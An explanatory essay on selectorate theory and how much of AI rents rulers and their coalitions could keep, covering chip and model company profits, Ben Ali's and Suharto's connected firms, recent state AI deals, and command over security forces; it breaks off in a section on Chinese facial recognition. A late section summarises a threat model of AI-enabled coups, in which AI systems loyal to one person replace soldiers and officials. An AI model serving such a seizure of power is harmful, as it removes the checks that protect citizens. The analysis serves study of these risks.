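# Private spoils of AI dominance and shared AI abundance: what rulers and their coalitions can keep

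## Why leaders with small coalitions pay in private goods

*The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), by the political scientists Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow, describes every political system by the sizes of two groups. The selectorate, of size S, is the people who have some say in choosing the leader. The winning coalition, of size W, is the part of the selectorate whose support the leader needs to stay in power. In a democracy, the selectorate is the adult citizens and the winning coalition is a majority or plurality of the voters. In a one-party state, the selectorate might be the party's members and the winning coalition its central committee. Selectorate theory assumes that all leaders want to stay in office and explains differences in policy by W and S. It bears on what a ruler stands to gain from AI because it gives a figure for how much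 of any new revenue a leader can keep. The revenue could come from AI dominance, a lead in AI large enough to let one country impose terms on others, or from AI abundance, a very large rise in what an economy can produce. A guaranteed national share would promise a country an assured portion of the gains from AI in place of a contest for dominance.

*Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2002) gives the example of a leader with $1,000 to spend. If she spends it all on a public good, which benefits everybody, each person in the country gets something worth $20. If she needs only ten supporters, she can instead spend it on private goods, which benefit only the people who receive them, and give each supporter $100 in cash. They would prefer the cash. If she needs a hundred, the cash comes to $10 each, and they would prefer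 the public good. The break-even point is fifty supporters, regardless of the leader's character.

### The model step by step

*Institutions, Incentives, and Power*, a set of University of Chicago lecture slides by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita (not the Bruce of the 2003 book), reduces the theory to one contest between a leader and a challenger. The winner controls a government budget, R. He can buy a public good that costs p and is worth 1 to every citizen, and he can pay x privately to each member of his coalition. He keeps whatever he doesn't spend, which economists call his rent. The country gains from buying the public good as long as p is less than the number of citizens, N.

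The leader and a challenger each announce an offer, and each member of the selectorate backs whoever makes him the better one. The leader falls if even one member of his coalition deserts.

The leader can credibly promise his supporters that they will stay in the coalition if he stays in office. The challenger cannot credibly promise to keep the people who help him take office, so every member of the selectorate expects a W/S chance of being in his coalition. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues argue that this is because everybody knows whom the present leader likes and trusts, while nobody learns whom the challenger favours until he holds office.

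To beat the leader, the challenger offers to spend all of R. If he spends it all on private payments, each coalition member gets R/W. Each supporter has a W/S chance of being in the coalition, so the offer is worth R/S to each supporter. If the challenger also buys the public good, only R − p remains for payments, and the offer is worth (R − p)/S + 1. The 1 is the value of the public good, which is certain because everyone receives it, whether or not they are in the coalition. Buying the public good therefore improves his offer whenever p is less than S.

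The leader's supporters are sure of their share. Suppose he spends an amount Δ on his W supporters, and could use part of it to buy a public good that costs p and is worth 1 to each of the country's N citizens. If he spends it all on cash, each supporter gets Δ/W. If he buys the public good and hands out the rest, each gets (Δ − p)/W + 1, which is more only if p is less than W. He therefore ignores the good's value to the other N − W citizens, and doesn't buy public goods with a price between W and N, even though they are worth more to the country than they cost. Benefits for everyone that cost him nothing are a separate case, covered with the design of a guaranteed national share.

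The leader must spend enough to leave each supporter as well off as the challenger's promise would. When p exceeds S, neither politician offers the public good, and the challenger's promise is worth R/S to each supporter. Matching it for all W supporters costs the leader (W/S)R. The same comparison gives his spending in the other two cases.

| Price of the public good | What the leader must spend | What he keeps |
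|---|---|---|
| p above S | (W/S)R | (1 − W/S)R |
| p between W and S | (W/S)(R − p) + W | (1 − W/S)R − W(1 − p/S) |
| p below W | (W/S)(R − p) + p | (1 − W/S)(R − p) |

In each row, the leader spends W/S of each extra unit of revenue R and keeps the remaining 1 − W/S, whatever the public good costs.

A simpler way to derive the fraction is to divide the budget equally among the whole selectorate. Each share is then R/S, which is what the challenger's gamble is worth to one person. The leader pays out W of these shares and keeps the other S − W, which would have gone to people whose support he doesn't need.

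A larger selectorate therefore makes a leader richer, since each supporter becomes easier to replace and so cheaper to keep. In the closing summary of the University of Chicago slides, rents fall as S grows. This must be a mistake, because the same summary has total spending falling as S grows, and rent is the budget minus spending. *Applications*, an MIT OpenCourseWare lecture on regime type and war, is consistent with the formula, since it has more money staying under the leader's control when W/S is smaller. Supporters have the opposite interest because their payment shrinks as S grows. The size of W makes no difference to them in this version of the model.

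### A thousand supporters and forty million

Suppose a country has 100 million citizens, all of them in the selectorate, and a budget of $100 billion. A public good that costs $1 billion and is worth $100 to each citizen is then worth $10 billion in total, ten times its cost.

| | W = 1,000 | W = 40 million |
|---|---|---|
| Fraction of each extra dollar the leader keeps | 99.999% | 60% |
| Highest price he will pay for the public good | $100,000 | $4 billion |
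| Does he buy it at $1 billion? | No | Yes |
| Total he spends to stay in power | $1.09 million | $40.6 billion |
| What he keeps | about $99.999 billion | $59.4 billion |

The leader with a thousand supporters doesn't buy the good, because it costs $1 billion and they value it at only $100,000 altogether. He gives them $1,090 each in cash instead. The leader with forty million supporters buys it, because they value it at $4 billion altogether, and also gives them $990 each in cash. If revenue then rises by another $1 billion, the small-coalition leader passes on $10,000 of it, while the large-coalition leader passes on $400 million.

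Neither column describes a real government. No general would stay loyal for $1,090, and the model produces that figure only because it treats all 100 million members of the selectorate as equally good replacements for him. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues acknowledge that their model also simplifies by giving everyone equal weight and every supporter the same payment. In practice, a ruler can choose his security chiefs and ministers from a much shorter list. If only 5,000 people could plausibly do the jobs of the thousand coalition members, W/S is 20 percent and the ruler keeps 80 percent of new revenue. In an actual autocracy, the relevant number is how many substitutes the ruler has, and the nominal size of the selectorate can be a very misleading guide to it.

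The 60 percent in the other column greatly overstates what a democratic leader can pocket. The model has no courts, auditors or budget law, so the leader keeps all the money that is not needed to beat a challenger. The results are even less plausible for smaller coalitions. According to the 2003 book, quoted in *Building Blocks of Politics*, an overview of the theory on the forum LessWrong, a leader in a parliamentary system with first-past-the-post elections needs a coalition of about a quarter of the selectorate or less. By the formula, a British prime minister would therefore keep at least three quarters of every new pound of revenue. The real gap between an autocrat and an elected leader is wider than the table suggests, but the additional difference comes from law and oversight, not coalition size.

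The exact fraction also depends on the contest happening only once. In the fuller model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, the rounds continue forever and each brings a new challenger. A challenger can give all of the first round's revenue to the people who bring him to power, but he cannot promise to keep them on afterwards. Let δ, between 0 and 1, be the weight people give to the next round relative to this one. Suppose there are no public goods and supporters value money one for one. A loyal supporter gets x in every round. A deserter gets R/W now and has a W/S chance of x in every round after that. Setting the two equal, the leader keeps a fraction δ(1 − W/S)/(1 − δW/S) of revenue. With δ at 0.9, the leader with a thousand supporters keeps 90 percent and the leader with forty million keeps 84 percent. A smaller W/S still means that the leader keeps more, at any δ between 0 and 1. But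 the gap between the two leaders is six percentage points, down from forty in the single contest, so arguments about AI revenue can safely rely on the ordering but not on the exact percentages.

### Tests across countries

The 2003 book tested the theory by regressing a long list of outcomes on coalition size, W. It built W and the size of the selectorate, S, from standard measures of democracy, chiefly the Polity IV score, a widely used rating of political regimes. The outcomes included savings, growth, government spending, civil liberties, peace, health and schooling, along with black markets, construction and corruption as signs of private goods. The estimated effects were large. Moving from the smallest coalition to the largest was associated with a 20 to 40 percent reduction in illiteracy and nearly 13.5 more years of life expectancy. W also seemed to explain outcomes better than democracy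 did when both were in the same equation.

Five years later *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival* (Clarke and Stone 2008) reran the regressions from the book's two core chapters and found a mistake in the method. W and democracy are highly correlated (0.8), so the regression has to separate them to show which is associated with, say, higher spending. The usual way is to include both. The book instead replaced the democracy score with its residual, the part of the score that W and S could not predict. That residual is uncorrelated with W by construction, so the regression attributes to W everything that W and democracy share. Clarke and Stone prove that the coefficient on W is then exactly what it would be if democracy were left out of the equation.

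After the correction, 28 of the 70 coefficients in the two chapters lost statistical significance, and five more became significant with the opposite sign. The coefficient on W for government spending went from 2.32 to −4.47, which would mean that larger coalitions go with lower spending. For savings, subtracting the 15.22 that belongs to democracy and income changed the coefficient from 12.64 to −2.58. The original estimate of the effect on life expectancy was more than four times too large.

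The correction weakened the results on private goods, which matter most for what a ruler and his supporters could keep for themselves. Coalition size no longer had a significant link with black markets, construction or corruption. Its link with kleptocracy, rulers' theft of public money, shrank by more than half and lost significance in one specification, and changed sign in another. Clarke and Stone also tried a different measure of W/S, drawn from Bingham Powell's work on elections. With it, ten results significantly contradicted the theory, 17 were not significant and two supported it.

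They acknowledge that the theory may be right and the data at fault. In the original tests, W takes only five values and S only three, and the book itself calls these measures "crude and primitive". W and W/S correlate at 0.99 in the data. This is a particular problem for the retention rate, 1 − W/S, which depends on W and S separately, because country data of this kind cannot distinguish a large selectorate from a small one when coalition size stays the same.

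Morrow, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, who developed the theory, replied the same year in *Retesting Selectorate Theory* (2008). They accepted the criticism of their method but rejected the conclusion. They ran new tests without residuals, controlling for the elements of democracy other than coalition size. The effect of coalition size was statistically significant and in the predicted direction for 28 of 31 public goods and private benefits. Coalition size also explained more of the variation than the other elements of democracy did for 25 of the 31.

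The two analyses reach different answers largely because they control for different things. W is a part of democracy as well as a rival explanation of democracy's effects. Clarke and Stone controlled for the whole democracy score, which may attribute part of W's effect to democracy. (They checked whether the overlap was too great for a regression to separate the two, and report that it was not.) Morrow and colleagues controlled only for the elements of democracy that W does not cover, so their answer depends on where one draws the line between W and the rest. Their reply re-establishes the general association between coalition size and policy. It gives much less reason to think that coalition size affects policy independently of the elections, free press and courts that usually come with it.

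Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2022), in *A new indicator of coalition size*, improved the measurement of W by rebuilding it from the indicators of V-Dem, a large database on political institutions. They compared how well the new measure and eight common indicators of regime type fitted data on 30 measures of government policy. The new measure generally fitted the data best, both across all regimes and among democracies and non-democracies separately. The result among non-democracies is the useful one here because the measure cannot succeed there merely by distinguishing democracies from dictatorships. However, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith also helped develop the theory, and a better fit does not prove cause.

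Wong's comparison of Hong Kong and Singapore comes closer to showing causation. It treats Hong Kong's political change in 1997 as an outside shock, with Singapore as the control, and compares how the provision of goods developed in each city. Provision of public goods increased with coalition size. Both cities are hybrids of democracy and autocracy, so the finding does not depend on comparing a democracy with an autocracy. However, the study relies on a single event, and much besides coalition size changed in Hong Kong in 1997.

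A leader with good reason to supply a public good may still be unable to. Cao and Ward (2015), in *Winning Coalition Size, State Capacity, and Time Horizons*, point out that many public goods need a competent state to plan, legislate and carry them out, and that some take years to arrive. A leader who expects to lose power soon will not invest in the slow ones. Testing this on air pollution, they found little support for selectorate theory in its basic form. They found more support for a modified version, in which a government supplies the good only if its coalition is large enough, its state capable enough and its regime durable enough. Countries that met all three conditions controlled pollution better than autocracies did.

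So a large coalition gives a leader a motive to spread new medicines or cheap services from AI, but a weak or short-lived government may still do little to spread them. The finding also doesn't show that rulers with small coalitions will become benevolent if they feel secure, because Cao and Ward make a large coalition one of the conditions.

### The laboratory

Countries with different political rules also differ in wealth, history and much else, but an experiment can vary the rules alone. In *Coalition Formation and Selectorate Theory*, Bausch (2017) had leaders play a game against other groups, divide the winnings within their own group and then stand for re-selection. Some leaders needed a large coalition to stay in power and others a small one.

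Leaders who needed many supporters relied heavily on public goods, while leaders who needed few were more likely to send private goods to particular people. Small-coalition leaders also rewarded loyalty, giving more private goods in later rounds to citizens who had backed them than to citizens who had not. Backing a large-coalition leader brought no such advantage.

The experiment is good evidence for the mechanism because people reacted to the size of the coalition as the theory requires, with no constitution or culture to explain it. It also supports the part of the model that at first seems least natural, the bond between a ruler and a few named supporters that outsiders cannot easily enter. However, the participants were not generals or ministers, and no one could arrest supporters who deserted. Neither the experiment nor the country studies establish that a ruler keeps 1 − W/S of new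 revenue.

### Club goods, fear and coalitions that change

The prediction for large coalitions has a weakness of its own. Arena and Nicoletti (2014), in *Selectorate theory, the democratic peace, and public goods provision*, argue that it depends on a few peculiar modelling choices that the theory's core assumptions do not justify. Without them, it no longer follows that leaders of inclusive regimes will rely on public goods. They may instead be more likely to provide club goods, which many people can share but from which outsiders can be kept. (The claim that democracies do not fight one another, which the theory's authors also derive, becomes ambiguous too.)

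In the simple model, a politician can only serve everybody or pay individuals. Suppose he could also provide a service that is worth 1 to each of his supporters and closed to everyone else, at a cost of c. If c is less than p, he prefers this service to the public good however large his coalition is. A leader with forty million supporters in a population of a hundred million then has a reason to look after his supporters, while the other sixty million people may go without.

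Real governments behave this way. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues cite Robert Bates on African agriculture, where state marketing boards bought crops at fixed prices, usually below the world price, while the same governments handed out cheap loans, fertilizer, seed and irrigation. Subsidies let a government choose which farmers gained, whereas a better crop price would have helped every farmer.

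For AI abundance, this objection is more damaging than the statistical dispute. It barely changes the account of rulers with small coalitions, who still pay a few people privately. But it weakens the assumption that an elected leader represents everybody, and therefore the idea that rulers with small coalitions want spoils while democracies want shared growth. Much depends on how easily a government can exclude people from a particular AI service, which varies by service.

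Other critics doubt the account of autocracy itself. In the simple model, one deserter is enough to bring the leader down, and a leader with a larger coalition always has to give away more. *Can't Coalesce, Can't Constrain* argues that a dictator who shares power with many elites is better protected than one who shares it with a few, because large groups have conflicting interests and struggle to act together. If that is right, an autocrat with a dozen powerful partners may have to give away more than one with several hundred weak ones, and W alone is not enough to tell which of them keeps more.

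Fear could also change how much a ruler must pay for support. Persico (2023), in *A Theory of Non-Democratic Redistribution and Public Good Provision*, models a contest in which politicians can see whom each citizen backs and can punish those who backed the loser. In equilibrium, people support the politician they expect to win, however much he promises. Matching the challenger's offer, as the leader does in the selectorate model, then no longer decides who keeps power. A ruler might keep even more than 1 − W/S if everyone expects him to survive, but paying generously could not save him if everyone expects him to fall.

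All the calculations above also treat W as fixed, but leaders have good reason to change it. In Smith's (2023) version of the theory, the size of the coalition depends on which threat the leader fears most. A leader who fears a mass uprising widens the coalition, which moves the country toward democracy, while one who fears a coup narrows it. In Bausch's laboratory study, leaders with small coalitions increased their own payoffs over time, apparently by dropping supporters once they had consolidated power. A ruler considering a new source of revenue may therefore have in mind a smaller coalition than the one he has to pay today.

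## Revenue from AI and control of AI firms

The fraction 1 − W/S describes what a leader can keep of revenue that has already reached the government. AI revenue goes to companies first, and they spend much of it on chips, electricity and salaries. A ruler can take only the rent without ruining the business. Rent is the income above what it costs to keep the people, machines and capital where they are. The amount depends on who earns rent from AI and for how long, and the ruler still needs a way to get hold of it.

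### Where the rent comes from

An AI company earns rent when it can charge well above its costs without losing customers, because they have no better alternative. This can happen when the company controls something scarce, such as the most advanced chips, when its model does things that no rival model can do yet, or when it owns the cloud service or office software through which customers already buy other services.

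Jackson and Kanik (2026), in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, model how an AI monopoly affects the rest of the economy. In their model, one sector uses labor to produce AI and another uses the AI in place of some of its workers. If many companies compete to sell AI, the price falls to cost and nobody earns a rent. A monopolist earns a rent by charging more and selling less, which slows adoption. Workers whom AI can replace then lose less of their wages, but total output is lower than under competition. A ruler who lives off an AI monopoly therefore has a reason to keep AI expensive, even though the country would have more to share if AI were cheap.

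### Chip makers earn most of the profit

Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter ended October 25, 2026. Its operating income was $77.5 billion, or 67% of revenue. Some of this income is an ordinary return on capital and years of research, but a company with close rivals could hardly keep so much.

By contrast, the companies that make the models have so far earned little or no rent. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, filed for a stock-market listing in October 2026 and reported revenue of $16.3 billion and a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of the year (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* (Financial Express, 2026) attributes $72.4 billion of that loss to a non-cash charge on convertible notes and similar instruments, which became more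 valuable as the company did. The operating loss was only $693 million, and the company's own adjusted measure shows a profit of $1.6 billion.

Most of Anthropic's revenue goes to the suppliers of its computing power. Compute and infrastructure cost it $8.9 billion in the first half, or 55% of its revenue. Its third-quarter revenue was about $17 billion, according to a CNBC report quoted in *Anthropic S-1* (Tsai, 2026). *Leading AI companies*, a page of data summaries from the research institute Epoch AI, puts its compute spending for that quarter at nearly $10 billion. Nvidia's net income over almost the same three months was $65.3 billion, nearly four times Anthropic's revenue.

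Cloud companies buy chips and rent computing power to model companies. About $60 billion of Nvidia's quarterly sales went to the largest cloud operators, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). Much of the cloud companies' AI revenue therefore goes to Nvidia, which makes that revenue a poor measure of their economic rent.

Where AI companies are based also matters to a ruler. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms together earn about 10 percent as much AI revenue as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. China's leaders may have more power over their AI companies than an American president has over his, but there is much less revenue to take.

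### How long the rent lasts

A lead in AI capability stops earning extra profit once a competitor sells an equally capable model. Prices for a fixed level of capability have fallen quickly. Stanford University's AI Index for 2025 tracked the price of models that match GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, on a standard test of knowledge. It fell from $20 per million tokens (pieces of words) in November 2022 to 7 cents in October 2024. A government that had seized the maker of GPT-3.5 for its revenue would have owned almost nothing of value two years later, unless the company had kept building better models.

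Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, add to the pressure. In October 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight model at cybersecurity, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, performed about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. The gap may differ in other fields, but if it is typical, a company has about half a year to sell a new capability before customers can get it elsewhere for little more than the cost of running it.

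Being first has not protected market share either. Epoch AI found that after each company passed $1 billion in annual revenue, Anthropic's revenue grew about tenfold a year and OpenAI's about 3.4-fold. At those rates, Anthropic would overtake OpenAI in mid-2026.

A company must therefore keep spending heavily to earn rent from its models. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. A ruler who diverted this kind of money to his supporters would probably have an outdated model within a year or so. Diverting oil revenue does much less damage to future income, because the oil stays in the ground.

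The rent from chips looks more durable because chips can't be downloaded, but the large buyers are developing alternatives. According to Epoch AI, Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs, doubled in computing power between the second and third quarters of 2026. Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026) reports that Nvidia expects its gross margin to fall from 74.8 percent to between 71 and 72 percent in the following quarter. That margin would still be very high, and a ruler with authority over Nvidia would have far more to take than one with authority over a model company.

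### Five ways to reach the money

A government can get at AI profits in several ways, and they differ in who receives the money.

| Route | Who receives the money first | When it becomes private spoils |
|---|---|---|
| Taxes and export fees | The treasury | Only if the ruler later diverts it through the budget |
| State equity | The treasury or a state fund | If allies run the fund, or the ruler uses the shares to obtain jobs and contracts for them |
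| Licences and entry rules | The owners of the protected companies | At once, if the owners are supporters or relatives |
| Procurement | The contractor | If the government favors supporters' companies or overpays them |
| Stakes held by relatives or allies | The ruler's family or coalition | At once |

Suppose an AI company makes a profit of $100 and pays 20 percent in tax. A ruler who can keep 80 percent of new revenue gets $16 of the $20 in tax. If his brother owns a quarter of the company, the brother's share of the remaining $80 is $20. The ruler's family then gets more from the stake than from the tax, and the income from the stake never appears in a government budget.

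Licences draw even less attention. Keeping competitors out of an industry costs the government nothing, while customers pay higher prices and the excluded companies lose business they might have had. This makes the route attractive to rulers and hard for outsiders to measure, although in Tunisia a revolution exposed the ownership records.

### The Ben Ali family's companies

After President Ben Ali fell in 2011, Tunisia's new government confiscated the assets of Ben Ali, his relatives and his in-laws, 114 people in all. The assets included about 400 companies, 550 properties and 367 bank accounts. The commission in charge valued them at about $13 billion, more than a quarter of the country's GDP that year. In *All in the Family*, Rijkers, Freund and Nucifora (2014) found 220 of the companies in the national business register and matched them to tax records.

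These companies accounted for less than 1 percent of wage jobs and 3.2 percent of private-sector output, but 21.3 percent of net private-sector profits. The profit share looks large because net profits are profits minus losses, and so many Tunisian companies reported losses that the total was small. Among companies that made a profit, the family's share of profits was 6.8 percent. The family's companies earned $233 million in 2010, a little over half a percent of GDP, according to the World Bank's *All in the Family, State Capture in Tunisia* (2014). A family could live extremely well on that, but it would be a minor item in a national budget.

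To find out where the profits came from, Rijkers and colleagues went through the 1993 investment law and the 22 decrees amending it, all signed by Ben Ali himself. They recorded which narrowly defined industries firms needed government permission to enter and which had restrictions on foreign investment. Then they compared the family's companies with others of similar size and age, inside and outside the restricted industries.

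The family's advantage came from the restrictions. Family ownership was associated with an extra 4 percentage points of market share in industries where companies needed permission to enter, and an extra 6.4 points where the law limited foreign investment. The average unconnected company in the permission industries had a share of only 0.27 percent. In industries without restrictions, the family's companies had no significant advantage in market share after accounting for size, and they made less profit than comparable competitors. If superior business talent explained the family's advantage, it should have helped them in those industries too.

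The rules also seem to have followed the family's interests. Family companies were present in 8 percent of all industry-year combinations, but in 9 of the 28 (32 percent) where a decree introduced new limits on foreign investment. For new permission requirements, the figure was 7 of 45 (16 percent), which is weaker evidence. Two years after his wedding, one son-in-law bought a car dealership, Ennakl, for 22 million dinars. The state then raised the dealership's import quotas almost fourfold. In 2009, 40 percent of the company sold on the stock market for 53 million dinars, which implies that the whole company was worth six times what he had paid.

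None of this fully proves that the restrictions caused the profits. The family may have taken over companies that were already successful, or entered industries that would have been profitable anyway. The later journal version, *All in the family* (Rijkers, Freund and Nucifora, 2017), attributes part of the pattern to relatives choosing the most profitable industries. The cause matters less for what a ruler's family can keep than for regulatory policy, because the family held the rent whether it created the monopoly or moved into one.

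Ben Ali still had to compete for power even though his family owned the companies. In the selectorate model, a challenger bids for support with the revenue he will control if he wins. If a new government can confiscate the family's companies, a challenger can promise them to his backers, and the ruler must pay his own supporters enough to beat that offer. The only wealth a challenger can't promise is wealth he couldn't reach after winning, such as money hidden abroad. The licences can also outlast the ruler. Rijkers, Nucifora and Freund warned that the rules behind the family's profits had stayed largely in place after the revolution, so new owners could benefit from them.

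### What Suharto's friendship was worth

Ownership records don't show which companies belong to friends of the ruler. Fisman (2001), in *Estimating the Value of Political Connections*, measured the value of such friendships from share prices in Indonesia, where President Suharto had ruled for decades and was rumored to be ill.

A consulting firm in Jakarta had rated the 25 largest business groups from 1 to 5 by how much their profits depended on political connections. The groups of Suharto's children got a 5, as did those of several longtime allies. Fisman identified six episodes between 1995 and 1997 when rumors about Suharto's health reached the market, and compared how shares in the groups' 79 listed companies moved. In all six, the more dependent companies did worse.

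Rumors of a cold and rumors of a stroke should have different effects, so Fisman used the fall in the whole Indonesian market, after removing movements shared with other Asian markets, as a measure of how seriously investors took each one. Let M be the market's return in percent. His regression gives the difference in return for each extra step on the dependency scale as

−0.19 + 0.28 × M

No rumor could show the full value of a connection to Suharto, because he survived them all. Fisman therefore asked investment bankers how far the market would have fallen if Suharto had died suddenly, and their most common answer was 20 percent. In a fall of that size, a company's shares would have lost about 5.8 percentage points more for each step up in dependence on him. The most dependent companies, four steps above the least dependent, would have lost about 23 points more than the least dependent.

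This is a rough estimate because, as Fisman acknowledges, it applies the formula to a shock far larger than any in his data. The statistical uncertainty in the 0.28 alone gives a range of about 6 to 40 points. But political dependence made no difference to returns in the week after the government floated the currency in August 1997, or on trading days that followed a fall of more than 2 percent in the US stock market, so the basic finding does not just reflect fragile companies suffering more from bad news.

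Connected companies also give supporters a more lasting reason to defend a ruler than cash does. A general can desert the day after he is paid, but a businessman whose licence depends on the president's favor stands to lose much of his company if the president falls. The same would apply to the owner of an AI company that relied on a ruler for chips, electricity or permission to export. A ruler could therefore value control over AI companies, including model companies with thin profits, even if they earned him very little.

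### AI deals since 2025

In the **United States**, the clearest claim on AI rent is a fee on chip exports. In August 2025, Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to give the government 15 percent of their revenue from certain AI chips sold in China in return for export licences. That December, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China a stronger chip, the H200, with 25 percent going to the government. Critics objected that the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports. Nvidia said it follows the rules the government sets. Because the stated recipient was the government, the fee is public revenue rather than private spoils, and it may raise very little. In November 2026, Nvidia assumed no revenue from data-center computing chips in China in its forecast for the next quarter, Mint reports.

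The government also became a shareholder. In August 2025, Intel announced that it would sell the US government 9.9 percent of the company for $8.9 billion, using grants and other funds already awarded to Intel. The government took no board seat and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. Any profit on the shares belongs to the state. A president could still use such a stake to press for factories or jobs in politically useful places, but he hardly needs one to put pressure on a company, since Trump had publicly demanded that Intel's chief executive resign two weeks before the deal.

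In the United Arab Emirates, the state is harder to separate from the ruling family. MGX, an investment company that Abu Dhabi set up in 2024, has bought into OpenAI and helped finance Stargate, OpenAI's data-center project. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is the country's national security adviser and the president's brother. The returns formally belong to MGX and its state-backed owners, but Tahnoon directs the money, and citizens have no election or independent legislature through which to object to how he uses it.

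One MGX deal also benefited an American president's family. In May 2025, World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company partly owned by the Trump family, announced that MGX would use its dollar-backed token to pay for a $2 billion investment in the exchange Binance. The issuer earns interest on the dollars behind the token. At 4 percent, $2 billion would bring in $80 million a year for as long as the tokens stayed in circulation. The same month, the United States and the Emirates announced plans for a huge AI campus in Abu Dhabi that would use American chips. Democratic senators alleged that the token deal gave a foreign government a way to buy influence. The White House replied that the president's assets were in a trust run by his children and that there was no conflict of interest. The payment and the chip plans are both public, but their timing doesn't establish that one was given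 in exchange for the other. If the allegation were true, the rent would have reached the president's family without passing through either country's treasury.

China relies on state funds and on small shareholdings with special rights. A national AI fund of about 60 billion yuan ($8 billion) started up in January 2025. Such funds move money from the state to companies, so any spoils go to whoever receives the investment. The special shares bring the state almost no revenue. In 2021, a state-backed entity took 1 percent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and the right to name one of its three directors. TikTok, which ByteDance then owned outright, has said that Chinese licensing rules for news required the arrangement and that it had no effect outside China. The board seat gives the government information and a say in what the company does, which can be worth far more to a ruler than a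 dividend.

The American and Chinese arrangements brought their governments money or influence, but neither shows a ruler pocketing AI rent as the Ben Ali family pocketed profits from cars and cement. The Emirati case comes closer, mainly because one family runs both the state and the fund. But Tunisia's ownership records became public only after a revolution, so we can conclude very little from the lack of similar evidence in current autocracies.

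### When the company has the upper hand

A ruler may fail to control an AI company, and the company may instead gain power over the ruler. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, describes a scenario in which governments desperate for growth and afraid of foreign rivals exempt AI companies from ordinary rules. The companies use this advantage to take over other industries, become partners of the security services, and could eventually threaten to cut off services that a whole country depends on. Carvalho considers this outcome unlikely but catastrophic. In his account, it depends on how hard it is to catch up with the leading companies, so open-weight models that trail by only half a year would make it much less likely.

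Control over a company is also separate from a claim on its profits. The Register, as quoted by Tsai, reports that Anthropic's seven founders will keep 50.1 percent of shareholder votes after the listing, while a trust appoints most of the board. Mowshowitz reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. Outside investors will therefore be able to own much of the company without running it, and a government that bought shares on the same terms would receive dividends but have very little power over the company.

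The shares themselves are a risky reward for supporters. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026) reports that some investors cut their valuation of Anthropic from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion within a week in October 2026. A coalition holding a tenth of the company would have lost $50 billion on paper that week, through no decision of the ruler's.

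## Security services and personal command over powerful AI

Command is the ability to have soldiers, police or AI systems carry out one's orders. A ruler can't split it among his supporters the way he can split shares in an AI company. A billion dollars shared among a thousand supporters gives each of them a million to spend without asking the others. Sharing a security service among them produces either a thousand small armed groups, which may fight one another, or a single force under a committee, whose members each have a vote but can't deploy the force on their own.

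The value of command also depends on how much of it rivals have. Myerson (2008), in *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, uses a standard formula for contests of this kind. A leader with n active supporters defeats a rival with m supporters with probability

n^s / (n^s + m^s)

where s measures how much an advantage in numbers counts. With s at 1.5, a leader with twice his rival's force wins 74 percent of the time. If the rival then doubles his force too, the odds go back to even. Higher incomes can make everyone in a country better off, but more armed power can't improve everyone's odds, because one side's chance of winning is the other side's chance of losing. A ruler who fears for his position therefore can't get what he wants from a general rise in prosperity.

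A ruler has to pay the people who keep him in power, but he doesn't have to give them control of anything. He has good reason not to, since a minister who commands troops can use them against him. Economists call a good excludable if its holder can keep others from using it. Command is excludable in a stricter sense than money, because a ruler can withhold it from his coalition as well as from the public.

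No ruler has yet had complete command of his security services, because his orders pass through officers, clerks and technicians, any of whom can refuse, delay or warn someone.

### Doing without people

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, starts from this dependence. Even a dictator needs soldiers to use force, civil servants to run the government and a large workforce to keep the economy going. Because all of them can refuse to cooperate, power is spread through society under any constitution. AI systems that outperform the best human experts, along with robots that can replace soldiers, would make their cooperation unnecessary. If the systems obeyed one person, a strike or a mutiny would no longer stop him. If he had seized power with the help of human allies, he could later replace them too.

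The argument depends on AI becoming far more capable than the systems of 2025, and this route to power also depends on armies and governments adopting such AI widely. Forethought doesn't expect AI to be slavishly loyal to leaders by default, because there will be pressure to make it follow the law. But leaders have an incentive to seek loyal systems, and fear of a foreign rival could hurry their adoption. The proposed remedies would divide command again: governments would buy military AI from several suppliers, the systems would have to obey the law, and no single person could direct enough of them to stage a coup.

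This argument about what could happen is more convincing about the use of force than about the many other things an army needs, such as repairs, electricity and chips. A ruler who no longer needs a thousand generals and officials might find that he now needs several hundred engineers and a foreign chip supplier, in which case he would still depend on a coalition, but with different members. Forethought responds that AI could take over physical work as well. It cites a rough estimate that the cost of running a humanoid robot could fall from $18 an hour to less than $1, but concedes that robots able to match people at every task still require significant technical progress.

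An AI system that was both capable and reliably loyal to a ruler might also free him from having to trade competence for loyalty. Egorov and Sonin (2026) note in their survey of the research, *The Political Economics of Non-democracy*, that dictators often give jobs that need competence to loyalists. A capable general is useful in a war but could also stage a coup, so the ruler may settle for a less capable one he trusts.

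If AI let a ruler do without supporters, he would gain mostly security and some money. A ruler whose supporters are easy to replace already keeps nearly all new revenue, so he would gain little more. If his supporters are hard to replace, he might keep only 80 percent now and would gain the other 20 percent. In both cases, he would also be rid of everyone who could remove him.

### Facial recognition and protest in China

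*AI-tocracy* (2023) provides some evidence on whether AI already helps a government control people. Beraja, Kao and colleagues studied how local governments in China buy and use facial recognition. They took 9,267 protests, public demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 from a database of world news. From nearly three million government contracts in a finance ministry database, they selected those that police and other public security agencies had signed with the country's 7,837 facial-recognition companies. They compared prefectures, the administrative areas below the province, quarter by quarter.

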